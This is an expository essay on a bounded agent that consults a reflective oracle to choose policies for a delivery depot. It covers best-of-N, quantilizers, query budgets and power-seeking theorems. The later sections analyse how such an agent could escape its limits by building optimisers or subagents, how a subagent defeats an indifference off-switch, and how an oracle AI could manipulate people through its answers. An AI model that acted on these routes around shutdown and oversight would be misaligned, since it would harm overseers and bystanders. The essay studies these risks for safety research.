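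To prove that such an oracle exists for all machines at once, Fallenstein and colleagues consider a table listing the probability that the oracle answers yes to each question and the probability that each machine outputs 1. In a permitted revision of the table, each answer must obey the oracle's rules, given the machines' probabilities in the original table. Each machine's probability must equal the original table's probability for its state one step later, averaged over any coin flips and oracle answers in that step. A correct oracle is a table that is a permitted revision of itself. A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists, provided that the permitted revisions form a set without gaps. The oracle meets this condition by answering randomly at the boundary, which fills the gap between a definite yes and a definite no.

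This proof gives no method for finding the table, but Fallenstein and colleagues give one for some finite lists of questions. Every machine on the list must consult the oracle at most B times, and only about questions on the list. They turn a list of n questions into a game with n × (2B + 1) players. Any Nash equilibrium of the game, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone, supplies the oracle's answers. With 1,000 questions and two consultations per machine, the game has 5,000 players. At the depot, however, S chooses its questions as it goes, so the list would have to cover all 2^100 strings it might submit.

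### Comparing two policies

An agent in a world that contains other agents like itself can't find the best action just by simulating the world, because the simulations may call one another forever. Fallenstein and colleagues replace the simulation with a single question. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and define a machine that outputs 1 with probability

[u(action 1) − u(action 0) + 1] / 2

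Here u(action 1) is the utility of what happens if the agent takes action 1. If the outcomes are uncertain, the machine's chance of outputting 1 is the average of this probability over the possible outcomes. The average is above ½ if action 1 has the higher expected utility, and below ½ if action 0 does. The agent asks whether it is above ½, then takes action 1 if so and action 0 if not. In a tie the agent may act at random, which does no harm.

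For two delivery policies worth 0.75 and 0.77, the probability is (0.77 − 0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.51, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the better policy. To choose among more than two options, the agent compares the best so far with the next one. S works in almost exactly the same way, except that it needs only comparisons, not scores.

When several such agents meet, they play a Nash equilibrium, and for every equilibrium of the game there is a reflective oracle that leads to it. More than one oracle can therefore be correct. Suppose the depot's program queries O on whether the program's expected utility is above 0.5, then uses the good route plan if the answer is yes and delivers nothing if it is no. Either answer would be correct, because O's answer determines the program's expected utility, which is 0.9 after a yes and 0 after a no.

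### Later work on reflective oracles

Some reflective oracles are limit computable, although the oracle of 2015 looked uncomputable. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) gave the first proof, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extended it to machines with more than two possible outputs. An ordinary computer can approach such an oracle's answers, but it can't determine how close it has come. O is therefore closer to computable than its definition suggests, but S still has no answer it can rely on by a deadline.

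The grain of truth problem in both titles is to find a broad class of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same class. Reflective oracles solve it, assuming all the players use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see how to justify this assumption for people, but think it more reasonable for an agent that predicts itself. The assumption seems fair for S and any successors it builds, because they would all consult O, but it is less plausible for a competing delivery firm.

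Another objection, from Meulemans and colleagues, is that when a machine might run forever without producing an output, a reflective oracle arbitrarily assigns the missing probability to 0 or 1, which affects any prediction that includes the machine. Their alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, answers questions about a single universal predictor and leaves the missing probability out. For each bit of output, a machine must first compute, without consulting the oracle, the maximum number of questions it may ask. Agents therefore cannot plan optimally over an infinite future, although they can plan any fixed number of steps ahead. All agents must also share one prior. The limit on questions resembles S's query budget, but it exists to make the mathematics work, and each machine sets its own.

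In a project report from August 2026, Kusum studies what a predictor with a reflective oracle can learn about a world it can't fully model. In one example, every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the other bits follow no computable pattern. The standard universal predictor can fail to learn even this rule. Kusum proved that the reflective version learns it, and more generally that no rule the reflective version could itself follow can outpredict it by more than a fixed total, which depends on the length of the program needed to state the rule. An oracle with this kind of prior could learn that a bridge closes after every storm warning without modeling storms.

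### Embedded agents and the bounded reasoner

Unlike AIXI, an *embedded* agent is part of its environment, as any real agent is. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) uses a reflective oracle to design one. The agent treats itself as part of the world, predicting its own actions along with its observations. Without the oracle, its actions would be too complex for its own hypotheses, and it would not be guaranteed to learn to predict them. The agent plans only one step ahead. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, and predicts its later actions instead of planning them.

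The design helps when an agent doesn't fully control what it does. Wyeth's example is a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its computer. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, planning each time to behave properly, whereas Wyeth's agent can learn that it tends to misbehave there. The same caution can also keep an agent from a goal it could reach. In another of the post's examples, an agent wants to reach a nearby island and swims very well, but after jumping into the water it could also choose to sink. If it doesn't trust itself to swim, it may never jump.

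Wyeth tried to prove that an agent sufficiently confident that it will keep acting the same way would be nearly optimal. A later note on the post marks the theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't normally take. Wyeth thinks the theorem may be fixable but doubts that it is true as stated. The same issue arises when O scores a complete policy. O can either assume that the depot's computer will carry out the policy faithfully or allow for faults.

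Wyeth had also considered a model closer to the proposal, in which AIXI sends a few bits of advice to a bounded reasoner, but gave it up because computation on AIXI's level seemed "too powerful" and left little of interest to say. This is one researcher's impression and no theorem supports it, but it fits best-completion queries well, because an adviser that has already found the best policy only has to provide it, and the reasoner contributes nothing. The reasoner has more to do with value queries, since the adviser evaluates only the options the reasoner finds.

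Wyeth concludes more broadly that the theory of AIXI can't directly explain how to reason with limited resources, because AIXI never has to limit its computation. A complete theory would have to describe something like the best program for a given machine, which is what Russell and Subramanian were looking for. Adding O to S doesn't provide that theory, because it doesn't specify how a small program should choose its candidates.

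### If somebody built the oracle

A working substitute for O would be a physical machine whose answers could affect what it predicts. If the depot's customers saw a forecast of late parcels and ordered elsewhere, the roads might clear and the parcels arrive on time. Even if a predictor took account of its own influence, there could be several forecasts that would each come true if it gave them, just as there are two correct oracles for the depot's program. Its designers would have to decide which forecast it should give.

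One way to limit this influence is to leave part of it out of the calculation. Arbital's *Advanced nonagent* describes a planning oracle that scores each plan on the assumption that people will carry it out. The oracle does not estimate or try to increase the chance that they will, so it has no reason to choose a plan for its persuasiveness. Restricting an AI to text would not achieve this, because an AI that still selects whatever output it expects to have the best consequences is an ordinary agent whose actions are sentences. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that even a confined AI could manipulate people through its answers.

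In the proposal, S is the main recipient of the answers and believes all of them. Suppose the substitute for O had goals of its own and S submitted a fixed list of 1,000 strings. The substitute could give the top score to whichever string it preferred, giving it about 10 bits of control over the outcome. It would have more control if S used earlier scores to choose later strings, and if S used best-completion queries, it could dictate all 100 bits of the policy. Value queries about a fixed list are therefore safer, even though they make S less effective.

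Arbital gives reasons to think that a system that only makes estimates could still have goals. An AI that outputs nothing except probabilities still has to decide what to compute next. Choosing computations for their usefulness is a goal-directed process, and an AI that can't do this may be too inefficient to work. Training might also produce a goal-directed process unintentionally, because the policies that earn the most reward may be ones that plan internally. Arbital presents these failures as hypothetical.

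Whether the system has to plan also depends on the type of query. The answer to a best-completion query is the value of the best plan, so a system that answers such queries reliably will generally have to do some form of planning. To answer a value query, it only has to work out the consequences of a given policy. But if that policy starts a large scheduler, or if the depot has clever competitors, the system has to predict what other planners will do and may have to reproduce some of their planning.

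One possible reply, which is correct for the imaginary O, is that O is a fixed mathematical function. V(π) is a weighted sum, so it has no goals, does not prefer one policy to another, and gains nothing when S believes it.

For a real system, the reply depends on three assumptions. First, the system must compute the intended function, without errors that systematically favour some policies. Second, the function must be fully specified. A reflective oracle's rules sometimes allow more than one answer, and whatever chooses between them affects what happens at the depot. Third, computing the function must not give the system a reason to affect the world. The commenter who expected a perfect predictor to take over the world to get more computing power was denying this third assumption. Even though the sum itself includes no goal of getting more memory, a machine built or trained to calculate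 it as accurately as possible might act to get some.

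## How far limits on time, memory and queries restrict the search

Suppose O is the imaginary oracle, so every score is correct. Whether a budget of 1,000 queries restricts S then depends on how S picks the strings it submits and what kind of question O can answer. The outcome ranges from finding a good string but missing about 10^27 better ones to finding the best of all 2^100 strings, as an agent without limits would.

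### Random candidates

The simplest search draws 1,000 strings at random, submits them all and keeps the one with the highest score. A string's rank is the fraction of all strings that score below it. Ignoring ties, a random string's rank is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N strings has a rank below u only if all N of them do, which has probability u^N. The winner's expected rank is therefore N/(N + 1), or 0.999 for 1,000 strings.

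AI developers use the same procedure, called *best-of-N*, to improve language models' answers. The model writes N answers, a second model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge the procedure by its win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats a fresh one from the same model. With exact scores and no ties, the win rate is also N/(N + 1), because the fresh answer beats the chosen one only if it is the best of all N + 1.

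A winner with a rank of 0.999 still scores lower than about 1.3 × 10^27 other strings. The search also achieves little as measured by KL divergence, which is how far one probability distribution departs from another. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that best-of-n departs from the distribution of its candidates by at most log(n) − (n − 1)/n. For 1,000 candidates this limit is about 8.5 bits, whereas always picking the single best string would give a divergence of 100 bits.

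A weak search also makes rare disasters unlikely. Suppose one string in a million would do something the designers would never approve. S can choose such a string only if one is among its candidates, and the chance of that is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000, or just under 0.1%. In general, no class of strings becomes more than N times as likely as it would be under random choice. This bound holds however highly O scores the class, and even if the scores are wrong, because they don't affect which strings S submits.

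The benefits are similarly limited. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that if utilities lie between 0 and 1, changing the values of the top fraction δ of candidates changes the expected utility of best-of-N by at most Nδ. With N = 1,000, the top millionth of strings can add at most 0.001 to S's expected utility, however good they are.

The bound depends on how S draws its candidates. In the delivery example, with strings read as programs, suppose that the depot's computer stops reading a string once it has a complete program. A program of k bits then accounts for 2^−k of all strings. If a dangerous program takes 20 bits, its share is about one in a million and the 0.1% figure applies. If the programming language has a command that does the same thing in 10 bits, the share is 1 in 1,024, and S has a 62% chance of submitting it.

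### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a design called a *quantilizer*, which limits harm in a similar way. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes it. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a human would be to take each one. It sorts the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few per cent. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

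Under the formal definition in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019), the probability that a q-quantilizer takes any given action is at most 1/q times that action's probability under the base distribution. A 0.001-quantilizer over random strings therefore has the same cap, a factor of 1,000, as picking the best of 1,000 random strings.

The cap matters most when the designers have left something out of the utility function, such as damage to kerbs and parked cars. The string that S chooses can't do more damage than all 1,000 candidates combined, so its expected damage is at most 1,000 times that of a random string. If a random schedule does £2 of damage a day on average, the chosen one does at most £2,000 a day on average. Taylor proved an equivalent bound for quantilizers. The expected damage from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that from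 its base distribution, and the limit for a 0.01-quantilizer is 100 times.

A 0.001-quantilizer does slightly better under the same cap. Its expected rank is 0.9995, compared with 0.9990 for best-of-1,000, which sometimes picks a string outside the top 0.1%. S could come very close to the quantilizer by submitting 100,000 random strings and picking at random from the best 100. The cap is still 1,000, so a larger query budget does not have to raise it.

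How much protection this gives depends on what the designers left out of the reward they specified. Carey divides an agent's performance into this explicit reward, U, and an implicit reward, I, which covers what they left out. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations. If the demonstrations lose at most k of implicit reward on average, and I is never positive, a q-quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected U minus k/q. With k = 0.0001 and q = 0.001, the expected loss of implicit reward is at most 0.1.

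The quantilizer's guarantee disappears if *I* is unbounded in both directions, because huge benefits in some demonstrations could cancel out huge harms in others and make the average look harmless. Only pure imitation of the demonstrations keeps a guarantee in that case. If the possible harm is bounded but the possible benefit is not, either imitation or plain maximisation gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

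Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel forward and stay up. On all three tasks, agents trained to maximise the flawed reward did badly by the true measure, and quantilizers did better. Compared with simple imitation, the 0.01-quantilizer did clearly better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including the only one where the theory gave a guarantee.

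A quantilizer may also avoid the satisficer's tendency to become a maximiser. MIRI notes that it will not hand over to a maximiser if doing so is bizarre enough under the base distribution. But Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Repetition also weakens the cap at the depot, because if S runs a new search every morning, a 0.1% chance of a disastrous string in each search becomes a 31% chance of at least one over a year.

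### The worth of one more query

S has a motive to get a larger query budget only if extra queries are worth something. Suppose that a string's utility equals its rank. After N random candidates, one more makes a difference only if it beats them all, and the chance of that is 1/(N + 1). If it does, the average improvement is 1/(N + 2), which is the average gap between neighbours when N + 1 random points divide the interval from 0 to 1. The next query is therefore worth

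1/((N + 1)(N + 2))

After 10 queries, one more would add 0.0076 to expected utility, and after 1,000 it would add about one millionth. For a depot with 10,000 parcels a day, the 1,001st query would get one more parcel delivered on time every hundred days. Doubling the budget from 1,000 to 2,000 queries would add only 0.0005 to expected utility.

Gui and colleagues give a more general formula, which multiplies the same fraction by the average slope of utility against rank near the top. The slope is steep when a few strings are far better than the rest and small when the best strings are about equally good, in which case the next query is worth even less.

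Utilities are *heavy-tailed* when extremely high values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose that the fraction of strings with a utility above x is 1/x², for any x of at least 1. The expected utility of the best string found then grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries, N, from 56 after 1,000 queries to 112 after 4,000. The 1,001st query adds about 0.028. The chance of a new record is still 1/(N + 1), but the average size of the improvement grows with N, so the expected gain from a query falls as 1/√N, compared with 1/N² when utility equals rank.

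A utility that stays between 0 and 1 can't have such a tail indefinitely, but it can appear to have one over the range S can search. Suppose that one string in a million is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. After 1,000 queries, the next is worth about 10^−6, the same as when utility equals rank. After 100,000, it is still worth 9 × 10^−7, compared with 10^−10 when utility equals rank. A copy of S with a million queries would have a 63% chance of finding a good string, compared with 0.1% for S with 1,000. Whether S has much use for a larger budget therefore depends on how the good policies are distributed, which the designers may not know.

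### Scores that contain errors

If the designers replace O with a working system that makes mistakes, a small query budget has another advantage. S compares fewer candidates, so the winner is less likely to owe its high score to an error. Gui and colleagues model each score as the candidate's true utility, which is bounded above and below, plus an independent random error. If the errors are normally distributed, more candidates always help. If the errors are heavy-tailed, and some budget does better than a random choice, there is a best budget. Beyond it, performance eventually falls back towards that of a random candidate, because the highest scores then come from extreme errors and give almost no information about how good the candidates are.

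They also examined 65 combinations of a task and a learned scoring model. In six of them, all on a programming task, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. One scoring model did best when choosing between only two answers, and its share of correct choices was about six percentage points lower when choosing among 32.

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N. They prove that it achieves an optimal win rate if the scoring model is usually right about which of two typical answers is better and the user picks a suitable N. Performance can still decline if N is too large, so they propose a variant that doesn't get worse as N grows. With exact scores, an extra candidate can never lower expected utility.

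### Searches that learn from the scores

Random search keeps only the highest score. A better program would use all the scores to work out what each bit does. The bound on rare classes no longer applies once S uses earlier scores to choose later strings.

In the easiest case, each bit adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whatever the other bits are:

V(b) = V(00…0) + w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₁₀₀b₁₀₀

S submits the string of 100 zeros, then the 100 strings that contain a single 1. Subtracting the first score from each later score gives the weight of the corresponding bit. S sets a bit to 1 if its weight is positive and to 0 otherwise. After 101 queries it has found the best of all 2^100 strings and has 899 queries left.

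The depot's table, with its 25 reports and 16 route plans, comes close to this case. Suppose a day's deliveries depend only on that morning's report and route plan. The table's utility is then a sum of 25 separate parts, one for each report, weighted by how often the report occurs. S can start with a table that uses the same plan for every report, which takes one query. For each report in turn, it then tries the other 15 plans and keeps the best of the 16. This takes 25 × 15 = 375 more queries, so S finds the best table with 376 queries in total.

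On the table reading, then, a budget of 1,000 does not restrict what S chooses. The search program is just two loops. A parent that looked for the best program within the limits, as Russell and Subramanian recommend, would install something like it rather than random search. A budget below 376 might restrict S. So would a utility that didn't split up so neatly, for instance because parcels left over from one day delayed the next day's vans.

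At the opposite extreme, one string is good and all the others are equally bad. Each failed query rules out only the string that S submitted, so no method of choosing strings improves on guessing. With 1,000 value queries, S has about an 8 × 10^−28 chance of finding the good string. Trying every string at a billion queries a second would take about 40 trillion years.

Between these extremes, the time limit can matter more than the query budget. Suppose that bits also interact in pairs, so that how much one bit adds to the utility depends on each of the others separately. The utility function then has 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 unknown weights, and S could learn them all with 5,051 value queries. S would still have to find the string that maximizes the resulting formula, and it might run out of time because no known method does this quickly in every case.

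### Best-completion queries

If O can answer best-completion queries, the structure of the utility function stops mattering.

Writing the best string one bit at a time takes up to 200 questions if S asks about both possible next bits, but S can do it with 101. It first asks about a blank string and learns the best score any string can reach. For each bit, it then asks only about writing 0. S writes 0 if the answer equals the best score and 1 otherwise. If O compared two beginnings directly, 100 comparisons would be enough.

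| How utility depends on the 100 bits | Value queries that suffice | Best-completion queries that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| A separate effect for each bit | 101 | 101 |
| A separate effect for each of 25 four-bit entries | 376 | 101 |
| One good string, all others equally bad | 2^100 − 1 | 101 |

With 1,000 queries, S could write out the best of about 5 × 10^300 possible 999-bit strings. The query budget limits only the length of the policy. The time limit hardly matters, because S does little more than copy down one bit per answer. O carries out the search, since its first answer is already a maximum over every string.

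### Averages over completions

An oracle could also score a partly written string by the average utility of its completions. Averages are easier to obtain, because if O accepts policies that toss coins, S can get them from ordinary value queries by submitting a policy that picks the remaining bits at random.

Following averages can also lead S to a worse string. Suppose that the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 are worth 10, 0, 6 and 6. Strings that begin with 0 average 5 and strings that begin with 1 average 6, so a search that follows the averages writes 1 and ends with 6. A best-completion query returns 10 for strings that begin with 0 and so leads S to the best string. Following the averages guarantees S only a value at least as high as the average of all the strings, here 5.5, rather than the best value, 10. This guarantee holds because one of the two possible next bits always has an average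 at least as high as the current one.

Averages can lead S to a single good string among bad ones. If the good string is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the half that contains it averages 2^−99 and the other half averages 0. S could find the good string by repeatedly choosing the half with the higher average, provided that O gives its answers to about 30 decimal places. If O rounded to 10 places, it would return 0 for both halves until S had guessed most of the bits correctly.

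Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, study averages of this kind for language models that reason in steps. Their ideal score for a partial solution is the average final score over all the ways the model might continue. An average suits their purpose because they aim to sample good solutions more often and don't need to find the best one. They prove that without scores for partial solutions, the computation needed to sample accurately can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T.

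Imperfect scores can also prevent this. Ideally, each partial solution's score equals the average score of its possible next steps. Zhu and Lu show that if the mismatch is at most a constant divided by T, the amount of search needed grows only polynomially. They also assume that no single step multiplies or divides the score by more than a fixed factor, which excludes the case where all but one string are worth 0. A substitute for O that gave approximate averages could therefore make a small query budget much more effective, though not on every problem.

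### Memory and the length of policies

Searching takes very little memory. The random search needs 338 bits for two 100-bit strings, a 64-bit score for each and a 10-bit count of queries. The search through the depot's table needs only a few more bits to record which report and plan it has reached. A best-completion search needs to store one partial string and the best score. More memory would not help any of these searches find better strings of the same length.

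Memory limits the length of the policies S can write down. With 1,000 bits of memory, the random search could handle strings of up to 431 bits, but the number of histories a policy has to cover grows quickly. The depot's table has 25 entries for one day. For two days, with the second day's plan depending on both reports, it has 25 + 625 = 650 entries and takes 2,600 bits. Writing out the best two-day table would take 2,601 best-completion queries, well over the budget.

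Leike and Hutter point out that the best policy for an agent with a fixed lifetime always fits in a finite number of bits, but that number may be enormous. S could avoid the problem if the designers let it query the oracle again each morning. Choosing four bits each morning takes five best-completion queries, so a budget of 1,000 would last 200 days. S could also submit a short program that computes the right entry when the depot needs it. Then m restricts the program only if it has to run on S's machine. A 100-bit program may need gigabytes of working memory, but S's own limit makes no difference if the depot's computer has that much.

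### A limited agent without an oracle

AIXItl, a version of AIXI that an ordinary computer could run in principle, shows how much computation O saves. Hutter constructs it in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* to perform at least as well, by its own measure of value, as any program that has at most l bits, takes at most t steps per cycle and meets a condition about proofs.

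Each candidate program must output an action and a rating that estimates the future reward the program will earn. A program could be selected just because it inflated its rating, so AIXItl admits only programs that it can prove never overrate themselves. Before it starts, it writes out every string up to a fixed length, checks which ones are valid proofs that a program never overrates itself, and keeps the proven programs that are at most l bits long. In every cycle it runs each of these programs for up to t steps, gives the lowest possible rating to any that haven't finished, and takes the action of the program with the highest rating.

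AIXItl takes on the order of t × 2^l steps per cycle. With l = 100 and t = 1,000, that is about 10^33 steps, or 40 million years on a machine doing 10^18 steps a second. The initial search for proofs also takes exponentially long. Because AIXItl continues each program's computation from one cycle to the next, it may have to store the state of an exponential number of programs, whereas S stores one or two strings. The guarantee also has a gap, because a good program may never overrate itself and still have no short proof that it doesn't.

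A value query replaces both the rating and the proof, because O's score for a program is correct. The factor of 2^l comes from trying every program, and value queries remove it only if the utility function has structure that S can exploit. Hutter thought it would probably be very difficult to eliminate the factor without giving up generality, and suggested more selective methods such as heuristic search and genetic algorithms. With best-completion queries, S needs only l + 1 queries to find the best program of l bits, whatever the utility function.

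## Why a small program can still choose a policy with large effects

The limits t, m and N restrict the work that S does before it settles on a string. Then the depot's computer carries out the string, and anything the string sets in motion runs on machines that the limits don't cover. The main objection to the proposal is an argument in four steps:

1. The limits apply only to S's own computation.
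2. Some short policies that take little work to carry out start much larger processes elsewhere.
3. O scores a policy by its consequences, including those of any process it starts.
4. Such policies can therefore score well, and S may choose one if its search finds one.

The conclusion is only that S may choose a policy with large effects, because a limited search can miss all such policies. By definition, O scores a policy's consequences, so the claims that need support are about where the limits apply and what short policies can start.

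### Three policies for the depot

Suppose the strings are programs, and S submits these three:

| Policy | Expected utility | Computing steps a day once it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule the vans directly | 0.90 | 10^6 |
| Rent outside computers to replan routes all day | 0.96 | 10^15 |
| Build an optimiser that looks for any way to raise punctuality and acts on it | 0.99 | 10^20 |

S uses one query and writes 100 bits for each of them. Those bits hold only 12 ordinary characters, far too few to write out an optimiser, but the string just has to name an existing program or a firm that will write one.

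A maximiser that has seen all three scores builds the optimiser. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.85 may accept any of the three policies, and if it picks one at random, it has a two-in-three chance of starting something much larger than itself. Raising the threshold to 0.95 increases that chance, because it rules out only the policy that schedules the vans directly.

The score of 0.99 is correct, so the optimiser would deliver almost everything on time. Whether that is bad depends on what the utility function leaves out. The optimiser might buy up the city's fuel or hold traffic lights at green for its vans, and if the utility function counts only punctual parcels, the score would include none of this harm. If the function included everything the designers cared about, they would want S to choose the third policy. But they made S small to protect themselves in case the function was wrong,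 and in this example its size does not protect them.

### Where the agent's limits stop

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, describe two models of a limited agent that can rewrite itself. In one, the agent has a fixed number of computing steps for each interaction with its environment and a fixed number of bits for its code and working memory. In each interaction, it outputs an action and the program that will choose the next action. However often the agent rewrites itself, each new program has to fit within the same limits. The best such agent chooses both good actions and good successor programs.

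In one of Orseau and Ring's models, the agent's computation takes place outside the environment, so no action can get the agent a faster machine. Their other model, *space-time embedded intelligence*, removes this separation. The environment runs the agent's program as it runs everything else. The model needs no time limit, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets. It still limits the length of the initial program, and Orseau and Ring interpret this limit as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. After the first step, the agent can be any size the environment allows.

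They illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square patch of cells, 10 by 10 for a 100-bit program. Its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern in the patch, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from elsewhere on the grid can destroy the heart, so the agent may have to learn to avoid them, and it may drift away from its original cells. The utility function could instead count the live cells in the whole grid. The best 100-bit patch would then be the one that best fills the grid with live cells.

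Orseau and Ring add that the boundary between agent and environment may quickly blur or disappear. If S's policy rents a data centre, it isn't clear whether the data centre's memory counts towards m. S still has only its few hundred bits if it doesn't count, but far more than its designers allowed if it does. The model supports the claim that a limit on the first program doesn't limit what that program starts, though it doesn't show that large agents usually do better than small ones.

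### Helpers that go on running

A ban on self-modification wouldn't close this gap, because S can leave its own code alone and build something else. One commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* noted that a satisficer that couldn't edit its own code could still build a maximiser. Another thought helpers were the real problem, because building a maximising "resource-gathering minion" is often a simple and effective way to reach a threshold, and the minion may carry on unsupervised after the satisficer is satisfied. Even a helper that is nowhere near a maximiser could be extremely dangerous, such as a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself.

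According to another comment, however, a satisficer might avoid trying to take over the world, because the attempt would provoke opposition and could fail. It might prefer to make modest demands that people are likely to grant. O's scores would take this into account, so if the city would close a depot for interfering with its traffic lights, a policy of interfering would score badly. The policies to worry about are therefore those that people would not notice or could not stop.

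A satisficer that may build a maximiser is not reflectively stable, but Arbital's *Reflective stability* defines stability separately for each feature of an agent. An agent that cares only about paperclips is stable in its goal, since it will only try to build agents with the same goal. S could be stable in its goal but not in its size, since the optimiser at the depot also works for punctuality.

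A proposed off-switch shows how an agent can get around a restriction by building a subagent. The off-switch is one of the "indifference" designs, which Armstrong (2017) describes as fairly simple changes to an agent's reward that make it indifferent to something, such as being turned off. Designers can use them when the safety property they want is hard to write directly into the reward.

The forum post *a probabilistic off switch that the agent is indifferent to* sets out the design. Before each run, a program draws a random number x between 0 and 10^100. The off-switch is defective only if x is 0. The program converts x into a code, y, that would take a powerful computer 0.1 seconds of intensive work to reverse, and then erases x. The agent's code contains y, and its utility is

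- the ordinary utility of its task, if x = 0;
- α/(1 + k), if x is anything else, where α is a very small number and k is the number of actions the agent takes.

In the worlds where the switch works, the agent can gain no more than α, so working out x is not worth the effort. It therefore acts as if x were 0, which would mean the switch is broken, so it doesn't care whether anyone presses it.

Armstrong pointed out in the comments that the agent could create a subagent to pursue the ordinary utility and then shut itself down. The formula penalises only the agent's own actions. If x isn't 0, an agent that does the job itself in a million actions gets about α/1,000,000, while one that starts a subagent and then stops takes two actions and gets α/3. If x is 0, the subagent does the job. Armstrong concluded that the design, like most indifference designs, is reflectively consistent but not reflectively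 stable. The post's author suggested making the utility 0 in the x = 0 case if the agent ever shuts itself down. Armstrong thought this might help, but noted that it still permits subagents without directly penalising them. The author has since added a note that the post no longer deserves attention. The gap Armstrong found still matters for any design that limits only the agent's own actions.

Armstrong also disliked relying on the resources a calculation takes to control what the agent finds out. That control would fail if the agent had an oracle, because O's scores would already reflect the true value of x. Since x is almost certainly not 0, every policy would score α or less, and the policy that does nothing would score highest.

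*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024) takes a newer approach, training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Under some further conditions, such an agent would never give up anything to make a longer run more likely, and so would never resist shutdown. But the agent is neutral only about how long it runs itself. Among runs of the same length, a depot agent trained this way would still prefer those with more punctual parcels, and could start an optimiser to get them.

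### Changing the rule of choice

If maximising leads S to build an optimiser, the designers might try a milder decision rule. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that this would help much. Its result covers every rule that chooses between options using only their expected utilities.

Their simplest example is Pac-Man, reduced to three outcomes. The player can die at once, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible utility functions. A maximiser survives under four of the six, because only two rank death highest. An agent that minimises utility also survives under four. A satisficer with a threshold of 3, which picks at random among the acceptable outcomes, is certain to survive under two of the functions and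 has an even chance under the other four, so it is never more likely to die than to survive.

The general theorem compares two sets of options, A and B. B contains n copies of A if n different ways of swapping the outcomes turn A into n separate parts of B while leaving the full set of available options unchanged. Every utility function has versions that assign the same utilities to the outcomes in a different order. If B contains n copies of A, at least n times as many of these versions make the agent more likely to choose from B as make it more likely to choose from A. Surviving or holding more resources usually makes more outcomes available, and this is the sense in which such agents "tend to seek power". If renting computers gave the depot nine copies of the outcomes it could reach without them, at least nine times as many versions of its utility function would favour renting as would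 oppose it.

Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for satisficers, for quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, and for agents that draw k options at random and take the best. The last kind of agent resembles S's random search, except that it draws from the possible results, while S draws from strings, most of which may do nothing useful. Turner and Tadepalli make a similar distinction between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination.

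The result can also fail to apply because an agent's search is too weak. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, far more outcomes are available to a player who leaves the first room. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, explores too poorly to learn to leave the room, whatever reward Turner and Tadepalli's scheme gives it for the items it collects. Changing the reward therefore can't redirect it to the outcomes outside. Similarly, if S never finds a string that rents a computer, it doesn't matter how many utility functions would favour renting. This protection depends on the search being weak, so S would lose it with best-completion queries.

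### What a count of utility functions can show

The theorem is a count of utility functions, but designers do not choose a utility function by randomly reassigning values to outcomes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) makes this objection to an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues, which applied only to optimal agents. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a utility function that favours robbery, but the existence of that function is almost no evidence about what Thorstad will do, or how easily Thorstad could have turned out otherwise. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would create many more criminal utility functions without making crime any more likely. Likewise, swapping values in the depot's utility function can produce one that rewards late parcels, but a designer was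 unlikely to write that function by accident.

In Thorstad's other example, designers change the environment by replacing an agent's single "shut down" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most versions of a utility function favour going there. Perhaps agents would go, which would give designers an easy way to make them harmless. But an intelligent agent might instead recognise that one Dreamland state is much like another, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what agents do. The depot's equivalent would be a million different ways of leaving the vans parked. O would not favour these options because of their number, since none of them delivers anything.

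Thorstad also argues that "power" in these theorems means the ability to achieve a range of goals, which an agent might want in order to benefit people. Showing that agents would find power useful doesn't show that they would pursue it regardless of the consequences, since they may care about other things. At the depot, whether this reply applies depends on the utility function, because S gives weight to other people's interests only if O's scores do.

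Turner has also become more critical of the earlier work and describes the later paper as more realistic. In a note added in May 2023 to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post on the optimal-agent results, Turner calls the post "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. This problem is less serious for S, which is built to choose by expected utility, than for a trained system, which may not end up pursuing its reward.

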